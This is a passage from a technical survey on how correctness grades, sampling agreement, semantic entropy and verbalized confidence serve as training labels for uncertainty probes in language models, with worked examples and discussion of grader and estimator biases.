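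Length also carries some real information, since wrong answers tend to be longer even when the judge does the grading. When Mistral's prompt included example answers, the average length of ten samples reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 under the judge, close to 0.732 for semantic entropy. A probe that uses length is therefore not necessarily exploiting a grading mistake, but it should at least beat length under a grader that doesn't penalise long answers.

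Because of this sensitivity, a researcher could pick a grader that favours a preferred method. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this deliberately for each of fourteen methods. They recorded how often each method ranked in the top three across their question-answering tests, first using an average over many judging models, then using the grader and settings that suited the method best. Perplexity ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time with the average and 44.4% with its best grader and settings, while answer length rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. TokenSAR, which weights tokens by their importance to the meaning, stayed at 6.2%. The experiment does not show that anyone has selected a grader this way in a published comparison.

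Some results hold across different graders. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) reports that its method, which cleans up a model's written reasoning before a detector reads it, performed strongly whether ROUGE-L, BLEURT or either of two judging models graded the answers.

### Training a probe on a grader's marks

The grader also labels the training data, so a probe can learn the grader's biases. If the grader marks many long correct answers as wrong, the probe will learn to give weight to anything in the hidden state that correlates with length.

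Srey and colleagues varied the labels used to train probes but kept the labels used to score them fixed. They trained the probes on Qwen-3-8B's answers to three question-answering datasets, using labels from ROUGE, AlignScore or a judge model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Training on the judge model's labels consistently gave the highest AUROC, across probes that read hidden states, attention patterns and output probabilities.

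The comparison favours the judge somewhat, because the study treats the judge's marks as the ground truth. A probe trained on those marks can score higher by learning patterns in them, including the judge's mistakes. But the judge made few mistakes on these datasets. The team had a person mark 100 answers from each dataset and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives kappa, with the share of identical marks in brackets.

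| Grader | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 (85%) | 0.23 (55%) | 0.76 (95%) |
| AlignScore | 0.73 (87%) | 0.22 (60%) | 0.76 (95%) |
| Judging model | 0.96 (98%) | 0.82 (94%) | 0.88 (97%) |

ROUGE-L misgraded nearly half of the answers on SciQ, a set of science questions. A probe trained on those grades learns something quite different from correctness, so most of the judge's advantage there is probably real.

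### The case for judging models, and its limits

Other comparisons with human marks also favour judging models. Santilli and colleagues collected four human marks for each of 450 answers and found that the judging model and AlignScore agreed best with people. Most word-overlap and embedding graders did poorly, and some did no better than chance because their cut-off gave nearly every answer the same mark.

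Janiak and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 for their judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L on 200 answers. They chose these answers to examine conflicts between the two graders, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

A judge that does well on one task can fail on another. When Srey and colleagues asked Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to mark 104 factual claims about books, it marked every one true. Its kappa was zero, and AUROC can't be computed from these marks because there are no claims marked false to compare with those marked true.

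The marks also depend on which model judges the answers and how the prompt is worded, and if the software samples the judge's reply, they can change between identical runs. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, which means a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that. Computing AUROC separately for four judges and averaging the results roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten judges brought little further gain. All the judging in their study cost about $40.

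A judge related to the model under test is a harder problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. A correctness grader instead compares one answer with a reference, but this doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in models that handle images and text even when they had a reference answer, and signs that Qwen-based models favour each other.

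The evidence on whether judges favour models from their own family is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of such favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that better answers can look like favouritism in simple comparisons.

The effect on a probe's score depends on which wrong answers the judge accepts. If it is equally lenient towards all of them, its mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score and the formula above applies. But *Who Judges Matters* also cites work that links self-preference to perplexity. If a judge tends to accept wrong answers that the tested model finds probable, those answers get low uncertainty scores and are marked right, which inflates the AUROC of perplexity and similar methods. The same could happen when one language model both grades the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, for example by deciding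 which samples have the same meaning in semantic entropy.

A judge from the same family as the model it grades can still be accurate. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, people marked 450 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, was among the graders closest to the human marks.

A program can check the answers to some tasks exactly, so those tasks need no judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests and writing tasks with rules that software can verify. On the writing tasks, only the largest judging models, with an adapted prompt, ranked the uncertainty methods similarly to the exact check. Exact checks avoid a judge's mistakes, but a probe that does well on code may not do well on factual questions.

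For factual questions, the most direct check is to have people grade a random sample of the answers. The sample gives estimates of *p* and *n* and can show whether the grader's mistakes are more common among long answers or answers the probe rates as certain. If the mistakes are not more common in either group, dividing the observed margin over 0.5 by *p* + *n* − 1 gives an estimate of the true margin. If they are, no such correction is valid, and the answers need to be graded again before anyone can rank the methods.

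## Sampling agreement and semantic entropy as labels

Sampling agreement and semantic entropy need no reference answers. But a program still has to decide whether two sampled answers match, and its mistakes affect these labels much as a grader's mistakes affect correctness labels.

### Two versions of agreement

Sampling agreement grew out of self-consistency, a 2022 technique that samples several solutions to a problem from a model and keeps the most common final answer. The share of samples that give this answer can be used as a confidence score. With *N* samples, the score ranges from 1/*N*, when every answer is different, to 1.

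Other studies use the share of samples that match the model's main answer, usually the greedy one. That answer may not be the most common. Suppose a model starts its answer with "New" 40% of the time and "Boston" 35%, and follows "New" with "York" 55% of the time and "Orleans" 45%. Greedy decoding gives "New York", which makes up only 22% of samples, while "Boston" makes up 35%.

Agreement with the main answer suits a probe meant to score that answer, because it describes that answer alone. The share of samples that give the most common answer describes the question instead. If only one answer is correct, the model's success rate cannot exceed this share.

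Some researchers average the similarity of all pairs of samples instead. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with five answers sampled at temperature 0.7, either separately or in a single call. Answers from a single call may depend on each other, so their agreement is harder to interpret.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Counting matching answers is easy when the answers are numbers or letters, but a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. Merging the two that mean Paris leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops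 to 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out the version that most later work follows:

1. Sample *N* answers to the question. They used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.
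3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group. The simplest estimate is the share of samples in it.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, summing over the groups.

Suppose we ask a model "Which city hosted the 1928 Olympics?" ten times, and it answers Amsterdam seven times and Paris, Antwerp and Los Angeles once each. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94 nats.

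An alternative to step 3 is to add up the probabilities the model gave to the sampled answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls the two versions histogram and rescaled semantic entropy. The rescaled version has to account for answer length, because a sentence is less probable than a single word. Suppose five samples say "Paris", with probability 0.4, and five name one other city in twelve-token sentences that each have probability 0.001. Counting samples gives each group half the total and an entropy of 0.69. Adding raw probabilities gives the Paris group 99.8% of the total and an entropy of 0.02, because the sentence group's probability is spread over many wordings that were never sampled.

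Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probability over the tokens in each answer. Each sentence then scores 0.56, and the entropy is 0.68. They acknowledge that this length normalisation has little theoretical justification.

The two versions detect wrong answers about equally well. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that, for one model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, their AUROCs differ by at most 0.013 on each of five datasets. Kossen and colleagues computed their probes' labels from shares, which avoids the length problem.

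The original formula of Kuhn and colleagues also differs in averaging −ln *p* over the groups, which gives each group the same weight however small it is. With the Olympics probabilities, the result is 1.82 instead of 0.94, so entropies from different papers may not be on the same scale.

### The two labels can rank questions in opposite orders

Now suppose the same model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with Canberra five times and Sydney five times.

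| Question (invented results) | Group sizes | Agreement with most common answer | Share of pairs that match | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 Olympics | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Capital of Australia | 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The model is more certain about the Olympics if we measure by agreement, but more certain about Australia if we measure by entropy. The measures differ because agreement depends only on the size of the largest group of answers, while entropy also rises when the remaining answers scatter. With ten samples and an agreement of 0.5, the entropy ranges from 0.69 if the other five answers are all the same to 1.50 if they are all different.

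Both orders are valid. Someone relying on the most common answer may care more about agreement, since at most half the Australia answers can be right. But how the answers scatter also helps predict errors. Kuhn and colleagues found that counting the distinct meanings among ten answers predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the gap was wider, at 0.66 and 0.77.

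### Temperature and truncation

Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most probable answers, which reduces entropy by different amounts for different questions. At temperature *T*, the probability of a one-token answer is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is its probability at temperature 1. Suppose the shares in the table are the model's exact probabilities at temperature 1 and each answer is one token. At temperature 0.5, Amsterdam's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.94, and the entropy of the Olympics question falls from 0.94 to 0.28. The entropy of the Australia question stays at 0.69, because squaring two equal probabilities leaves them equal. Lowering the temperature therefore reverses which question has the higher entropy.

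Farquhar and colleagues also truncate the distribution, sampling at each step from only the 50 most probable tokens, and of those only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.92 and another 0.08 will then always produce the first, so its measured semantic entropy is zero, although the untruncated distribution has an entropy of 0.28. These settings do not meet Keeling and Street's recommendation to sample at temperature 1 from the full distribution.

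Studies differ on how much temperature matters for detecting errors. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues found the method fairly insensitive to sampling details. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of clinical questions, found little difference between 0.6 and 1.0, except that accuracy and calibration fell for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B. For models that also process images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports the best results between 0.8 and 1.0. Even when AUROC is stable, the labels may not be, because AUROC summarises thousands of comparisons and many questions can change rank without changing it much.

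### Ten samples usually give too low an entropy

A small sample misses rare answers, so the entropy computed from each answer's share of the samples is too low on average. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The true entropy is 0.33, but ten samples all agree 35% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. The average estimate from ten samples is 0.27.

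The gap grows with the number of possible meanings *r*. For a large number of samples *n*, it is about (*r* − 1)/(2*n*) nats, a classical result restated in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026). An estimate from ten samples also cannot exceed 2.30 nats, even if the model has a hundred equally likely answers and a true entropy of 4.61 nats.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the error in ten-sample estimates of semantic entropy by comparing them with 100-sample estimates in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04 across five models, or a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats. On HotpotQA, where the model answers from supplied text, typical errors were 0.3 to 0.8 nats. The 100-sample estimates are probably somewhat low as well, so the true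 errors may be larger.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate a region's diversity from a small sample of animals, and McCabe and colleagues borrowed their correction, the Chao–Shen estimator. It uses the number of answers that appear exactly once to estimate how much the sample missed. In the Olympics example, three of the ten answers appear once, so the model has an estimated 30% chance of giving an unseen answer next. The estimator scales the observed shares down by 30%, then divides each group's term in the entropy by the chance that ten samples would include that group. This raises the entropy of the Olympics question from 0.94 to 1.43 and leaves the Australia question at 0.69, because none of its answers appears only once.

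A variant by McCabe and colleagues cut the typical error on BioASQ to between 0.8 and 0.9 nats and ranked above the uncorrected entropy at detecting wrong answers. But the basic correction fails when all ten answers differ, because it estimates that the sample has covered none of the distribution. In that case, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses an estimate based on the similarities between answers instead. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and that estimators with less bias tend to vary more from sample to sample. A correction can therefore replace systematic error in the training labels with random error.

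More samples reduce both kinds of error, but most researchers choose the number of samples by how well the score detects wrong answers. Detection improves little beyond a small number of samples, around 15 in *Visual Semantic Entropy*. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* varies the number by question, drawing more samples until its estimate of the entropy is precise enough.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

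The entailment test in step 2 usually relies on a second language model. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They labelled 300 generations by hand and found the model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

McCabe and colleagues tested a newer DeBERTa model on questions with many possible answers. When a person judged that all the responses to a question meant the same, the model classified 89% of pairs as equivalent. Errors at that rate can change the entropy considerably. For example, putting one of ten equivalent answers in its own group gets nine of the 45 pairs wrong and raises the entropy from zero to 0.33. Wrongly splitting groups raises the entropy and missing unsampled answers lowers it, so the estimate may be too high or too low.

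Differences in length cause many of the wrong splits. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose sentence embeddings had the opposite fault, giving a similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other had the key fact changed.

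Answers can also differ in how specific they are. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama model when BSkyB's digital service was launched, some samples said 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged the question as uncertain. If three answers in ten gave only the year, the entropy would be 0.61.

A looser rule avoids this. For the short claims in their biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. *Clustered Self-Assessment* merges any two answers that don't contradict each other, which could put unrelated answers together. For programming tasks, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups solutions by what the code does instead of by entailment.

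The grouping can also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the model matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the program starts with B, all three end up in one group, but if it starts with A, C ends up in a separate group.

Longer answers are harder still, because two paragraphs can agree on some facts and differ on others. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each text into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to every question. A claim's score is the average entropy across its questions, so it also depends on how well the questions were written.

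Hoche and colleagues argue that the comparison model limits these methods more than the formula applied afterwards. They trained a replacement to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact. Using it in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 tests, and their best version reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. However, training it required knowing which sampled answers were correct, though only for questions that were not in the tests. Two correct answers counted as a match, and a correct and an incorrect answer counted as a mismatch.

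### The cut-off between high and low

Researchers need a cut-off to turn semantic entropy into a label of 0 or 1, and they usually derive it from the data.

The simplest rule is a median split, which labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "high". Kossen and colleagues instead choose the cut-off that minimises the sum of squared distances between each entropy and its class average. The table applies both rules to two invented sets of six questions.

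| Set | Entropies | Median split: high means | Kossen and colleagues' rule: high means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.61, 0.69 | 0.50 and above | 0.33 and above |
| Hard | 0.50, 0.94, 1.50, 1.97, 2.16, 2.30 | 1.97 and above | 1.50 and above |

A question whose answers split eight to two has an entropy of 0.50. Either rule labels it high in the easy set and low in the hard one, although the model's behaviour is the same. Changing the model has the same effect as changing the questions. If a stronger model produced the easy set and a weaker one the hard set, "high" would mean more disagreement for the weaker model. Without ties, a median split also labels half of the questions uncertain, however good the model is. If more than half of the entropies are zero, the median is zero, and a single stray answer is enough to label a question "high".

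A cut-off also turns sampling noise into labelling errors. In the easy set, Kossen and colleagues' rule labels a question low if its semantic entropy is zero and high otherwise. The earlier question with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would be labelled low in 35% of samples of ten answers and high in the rest.

*KA2L* (2026) uses what it calls a dynamic threshold, the cut-off that minimises the squared difference between the binary label and the raw entropy. But if the labels are 0 and 1 and the entropy is not rescaled, the best cut-off is always 0.5, because any entropy above 0.5 is closer to 1 and any below it is closer to 0. Using the same cut-off for every dataset makes the labels comparable across datasets, but 0.5 nats is an arbitrary boundary for uncertainty. *KA2L* also renames the two classes "known" and "unknown", which goes beyond what the entropy measures.

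### Whether the labels concern the model alone

Kossen and colleagues give two reasons for training probes on semantic entropy. First, it can be computed for any suitable questions without reference answers. Second, they regard it as an inherent property of the model, so they expect hidden states to encode it more directly than correctness, which also depends on facts outside the model.

The first reason mostly holds. Collecting the labels requires computing time but no answer key, so a researcher can train a probe on questions that no one has answered.

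The second claim is too strong as stated. A model's semantic entropy changes with the sampling temperature and the entailment model, so the label describes how the model behaves under one procedure. Fixing the procedure makes comparisons fairer, but the label can still reflect things outside the model. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses semantic entropy to label a model that searches the web before answering. It notes that the information its probes recover may reflect gaps and conflicts in the search results as well as uncertainty about the answer.

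Using the labels to find out what a model knows also assumes that the model answers consistently when it knows the answer and inconsistently when it doesn't. The evidence partly supports this. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. They claim only to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model might name the right variant of a protein on one run and the wrong variant on the next.

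But consistent answers can be wrong. On the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an average semantic entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, both close to zero. Its settings, five samples at temperature 0.7 with truncation, probably lowered both figures. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that many of Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, and that how well entropy detects errors depends heavily on the model.

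Training can also make answers consistent without adding knowledge. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that all ten samples fell into one group on 40% of questions, and attributes this to training on human feedback, which makes answers less varied. Semantic entropy gives all of these questions the same score, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. The average entropy of the token probabilities within an answer still reached 0.603, so those probabilities held some information about errors that the samples did not show. If the paper's explanation is right, two models with the same knowledge could get different labels because of how they were trained to respond.

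Refusals are an extreme case because a model that replies "I don't know" ten times has an agreement of 1.0 and an entropy of zero, the same as one that gives the right answer every time. GPT-4 often declined to answer in the biography experiment, so Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown".

Varied answers do not necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge. A model asked repeatedly to name a continent could give seven different answers, all of them correct.

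## Verbalized confidence as the label

Verbalized confidence needs no reference answer, repeated sampling or grader, because the model's reply is already a number or a phrase from a fixed list.

### Versions of the label

Numerical ratings usually run from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. For verbal ratings, the prompt may list ten classes from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The researcher then converts the chosen class to the midpoint of its range, so "Highly likely" becomes 0.85.

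A rating the model gives before answering describes the question, much as a success rate does, while a rating it gives afterwards describes that particular answer. For a question that a model gets right six times in ten, the ideal rating beforehand is 60%, but the ideal rating afterwards is high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) collects ratings both before and after the model solves a problem.

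The model can rate its confidence in an answer right after giving it, in the same reply, or the researcher can paste the answer into a new prompt and ask for the rating. The pasted answer doesn't have to be one the model wrote.

### A probe for a report

A probe trained on verbalized confidence predicts the model's stated confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate.

A probe that predicts every rating exactly has the same AUROC for correctness as the ratings themselves. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that Gemma 3 27B's ratings of its own trivia answers had an AUROC of 0.71, while the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.75. A perfect probe for this model's ratings would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average log-probability, which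 needs no probe.

The ratings also vary with the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues collected Gemma's ratings when it first answered and again when they showed it the same answers in a new prompt. The two sets correlated at 0.63, so each explains only about 40% of the variance in the other. Gemma used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the difference.

A model's confidence ratings may be more closely tied to what it does next than to whether it is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites experiments in which stated confidence was a better predictor of a model's later decision to commit or abstain than of correctness.

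### Where a rating comes from

Kumaran and colleagues asked whether a model works out its confidence only when someone requests a rating. Their prompt showed Gemma a question and its earlier answer, followed by a newline, the list of ten classes and a final "Confidence:". The request comes after the newline, so the hidden state there cannot depend on it. The team intervened on that state in four ways:

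1. **Steering.** They averaged the hidden states for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and for 25 rated "No chance", and took the difference. Adding this difference at the newline raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon it peaked later, at layers 30 to 35.
2. **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original state at the newline, at layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the token after the newline recovered none.
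3. **Mean-ablation.** They replaced the state at the newline with an average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated answers. This partly disrupted the ratings.
4. **Swapping.** They moved the newline state from a low-rated answer into the run for a high-rated one, and the rating fell. The reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings.

The swaps are good evidence that the newline state carries confidence and not just the content of the answer. The steering direction came only from correct answers, so it is not simply the difference between right and wrong answers. But the low recovery from patching and the partial disruption from ablation suggest that other positions contribute too.

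Another experiment traced how the information reaches the rating, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking its attention to the newline changed about 21%. So the model seems to retrieve an evaluation it has already made.

Most of these results also held for a smaller Qwen model and the reasoning model Magistral Small, and for maths and multiple-choice questions. But they don't quite show that models evaluate their answers in ordinary use. Gemma's prompt opens with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave before, which might itself cause the evaluation.

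Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether ratings only reflect the probability of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and hidden states at the newline explained a further 38%. The team concludes that ratings reflect a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The figures do show that ratings contain more than token probabilities, but the rest need not be information about correctness. It could include, for example, a tendency to give higher ratings on familiar topics.

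### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared a probe for stated confidence with a probe for accuracy. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked only how confident it was that it could solve it. Miao and Ungar read the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

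The accuracy label was the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. Both probes were ridge regressions, linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. On held-out questions for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance in its label (an R² of 0.55), and the confidence probe explained 85%.

Miao and Ungar then measured the cosine similarity of the two weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

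Near-perpendicular weights are weak evidence for that conclusion. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, then

cosine = *w*₁ᵀ*w*₂ / (|*w*₁| |*w*₂|)

correlation of outputs = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ · *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)

The two formulas agree when all the numbers in the hidden state have equal variance and are uncorrelated, but otherwise they can differ widely. For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with variance 1, that correlate at 0.9. If one probe uses only the first number, with weights (1, 0), and the other uses only the second, with weights (0, 1), the cosine between their weights is 0, but their outputs correlate at 0.9.

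Two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would also have a cosine near zero, typically about 0.02 in magnitude. Cohen and colleagues found that even probes for the same kind of label, correctness, can be nearly perpendicular when trained on different datasets. Miao and Ungar's two probes came from different prompts, which could also make their weights nearly perpendicular.

If the cosine between *w*₁ and *w*₂ is exactly zero, adding any multiple of *w*₂ to a hidden state leaves the output of the *w*₁ probe unchanged. That matters for steering, but the two probes' outputs can still be related across questions.

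Miao and Ungar acknowledge that a single pair of directions could miss shared structure, and they report further tests on hidden states matched between the two labels. For each label, they found ten predictive directions. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its R². Removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%, so the overlap was not negligible at some layers. They also looked for the combinations of directions, one from each set, whose outputs correlated most strongly. The highest correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers, with a maximum of 0.40. These tests are much better evidence than the cosine that the two signals are weakly related.

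*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also reports nearly perpendicular weights for two probes, with a cosine of 0.007. One probe predicted whether the model would endorse its answer when asked to check it, and the other predicted a sampling-based estimate of whether the model could answer at all. A more direct test added the checking probe's output to a regression that already contained the sampling-based estimate, stated confidence and token probabilities. The AUROC for the correctness of the model's second answer rose from 0.915 to 0.934, so the probe carried information that those scores lacked.

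### How far the two papers conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as largely detached from accuracy. Their main experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, base version |
| What the model rates | A finished answer | Its chance of solving a problem |
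| Where they read the hidden state | Just after the answer | End of the prompt, before any answer |
| Main evidence | Effect on ratings of changing hidden states | Angle between probe weights |

The two teams' measurements don't contradict each other. Both teams predicted stated confidence from hidden states with a linear probe, and both raised or lowered it by steering. Kumaran and colleagues did not measure the angle between the confidence and correctness directions, and Miao and Ungar's main results don't use hidden states from after an answer. An AUROC of 0.71 also fits both accounts, since it means the ratings carry some information about correctness but leave out much of it.

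A direct comparison would fit both probes to the same model at the newline after the answer and measure how strongly their outputs correlate on new questions.

### The request changes the rating

Instructions about how to rate confidence can change the label drastically. Miao and Ungar wrote notes to add to their confidence prompt, such as one telling the model to assume it was probably wrong. In a pilot study, they tuned the notes to produce ratings ranging from 10–20% to 80–95%. They expected ratings of 95–100% without a note. Most benchmarks ask for confidence with a single prompt template, which, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, assumes that the phrasing makes no difference.

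The steering direction comes from comparing high-rated and low-rated versions of the same question. This controls for the question's difficulty, but the versions differ mainly in the note, so the direction may partly represent an instruction to sound sure or unsure.

Verbalized confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, inserted answers into the replies of five open models and had each model fill in only the probability. On TriviaQA, the dataset's main form of a right answer got a rating 0.114 higher than another accepted form. Across their four datasets, a right answer got a rating only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and the two ratings were identical in 46% of pairs.

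When the models rated their own answers, the average AUROC was 0.702. Much of that score probably comes from differences between questions, since the ratings hardly separated right from wrong answers inserted for the same question. If so, even a rating of a finished answer may mostly reflect how hard the question looks. The comparison isn't exact, because the models had not written most of the inserted answers.

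Kim and Kang also show that whether stated confidence appears better than token probabilities can depend on the prompt used to calculate those probabilities. They kept the answers and confidence ratings fixed and calculated the probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question, well below the ratings, but reached 0.757 and beat the ratings after the prompt that had produced the answer. The method that scored higher changed in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only changes larger than statistical noise.

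### Ratings cluster near the top

A probe can't learn to predict differences in stated confidence if the model gives nearly every answer the same rating. The preregistered study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for an answer and then a percentage confidence. On average, 91.7% of ratings were 95 or higher, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. The model at 96.8% rated only about 17 of its 524 answers below 95, which is too few to train a probe to recognise low confidence.

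The AUROC of these ratings was between 0.53 and 0.68. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports a more extreme case in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On chains of arithmetic problems, the models' ratings collapsed to two values, and the error rate was about the same for both.

Cacioli also tried verbal classes in place of percentages. In five of the seven models, accuracy fell below 5%. This is weak evidence about verbal ratings in general, because the quoted prompt contains an instruction to rate "the answer above" but no instruction to answer anything. Kumaran and colleagues used nearly the same wording without trouble, but their prompt did contain an answer.

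Larger models also favour a few confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three datasets. The three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68.4% of its answers exactly 100, but only 79% of those answers were right.

Although the ratings clustered on a few values, they still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with average AUROCs ranging from 0.74 to 0.88. After adjusting for accuracy on the task, every model's ratings separated them better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100, although the gain for GPT-5.2 was small. When the scale started at 60 instead of 0, the ratings still clustered near the top.

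### Training a model to state its confidence

If the default ratings are poor, one option is to train the model to give better ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B using ten sampled answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The target confidence for each question depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The paper calls this target self-consistency, but that term usually means agreement among samples. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an agreement of 1.0, but its target here was 5%. The experiment therefore trained stated confidence on the success rate, which requires reference answers.

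The paper's "self-consistency" score predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.999 because the score is itself a count of correct answers. The AUROC therefore doesn't measure how well agreement detects errors.

The registered plan made the model's ratings worse, lowering AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509. To avoid training on wrong answers, the plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had high targets, so the model had few examples of low confidence to learn from.

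Cacioli then removed the filter, which was not part of the registered plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets. But the trained model rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%, and it answered 49.7% of questions correctly, down from 57.2%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it rated 95%. Correctness probes on the original model's hidden states scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token position, so the best probes still beat the trained ratings.

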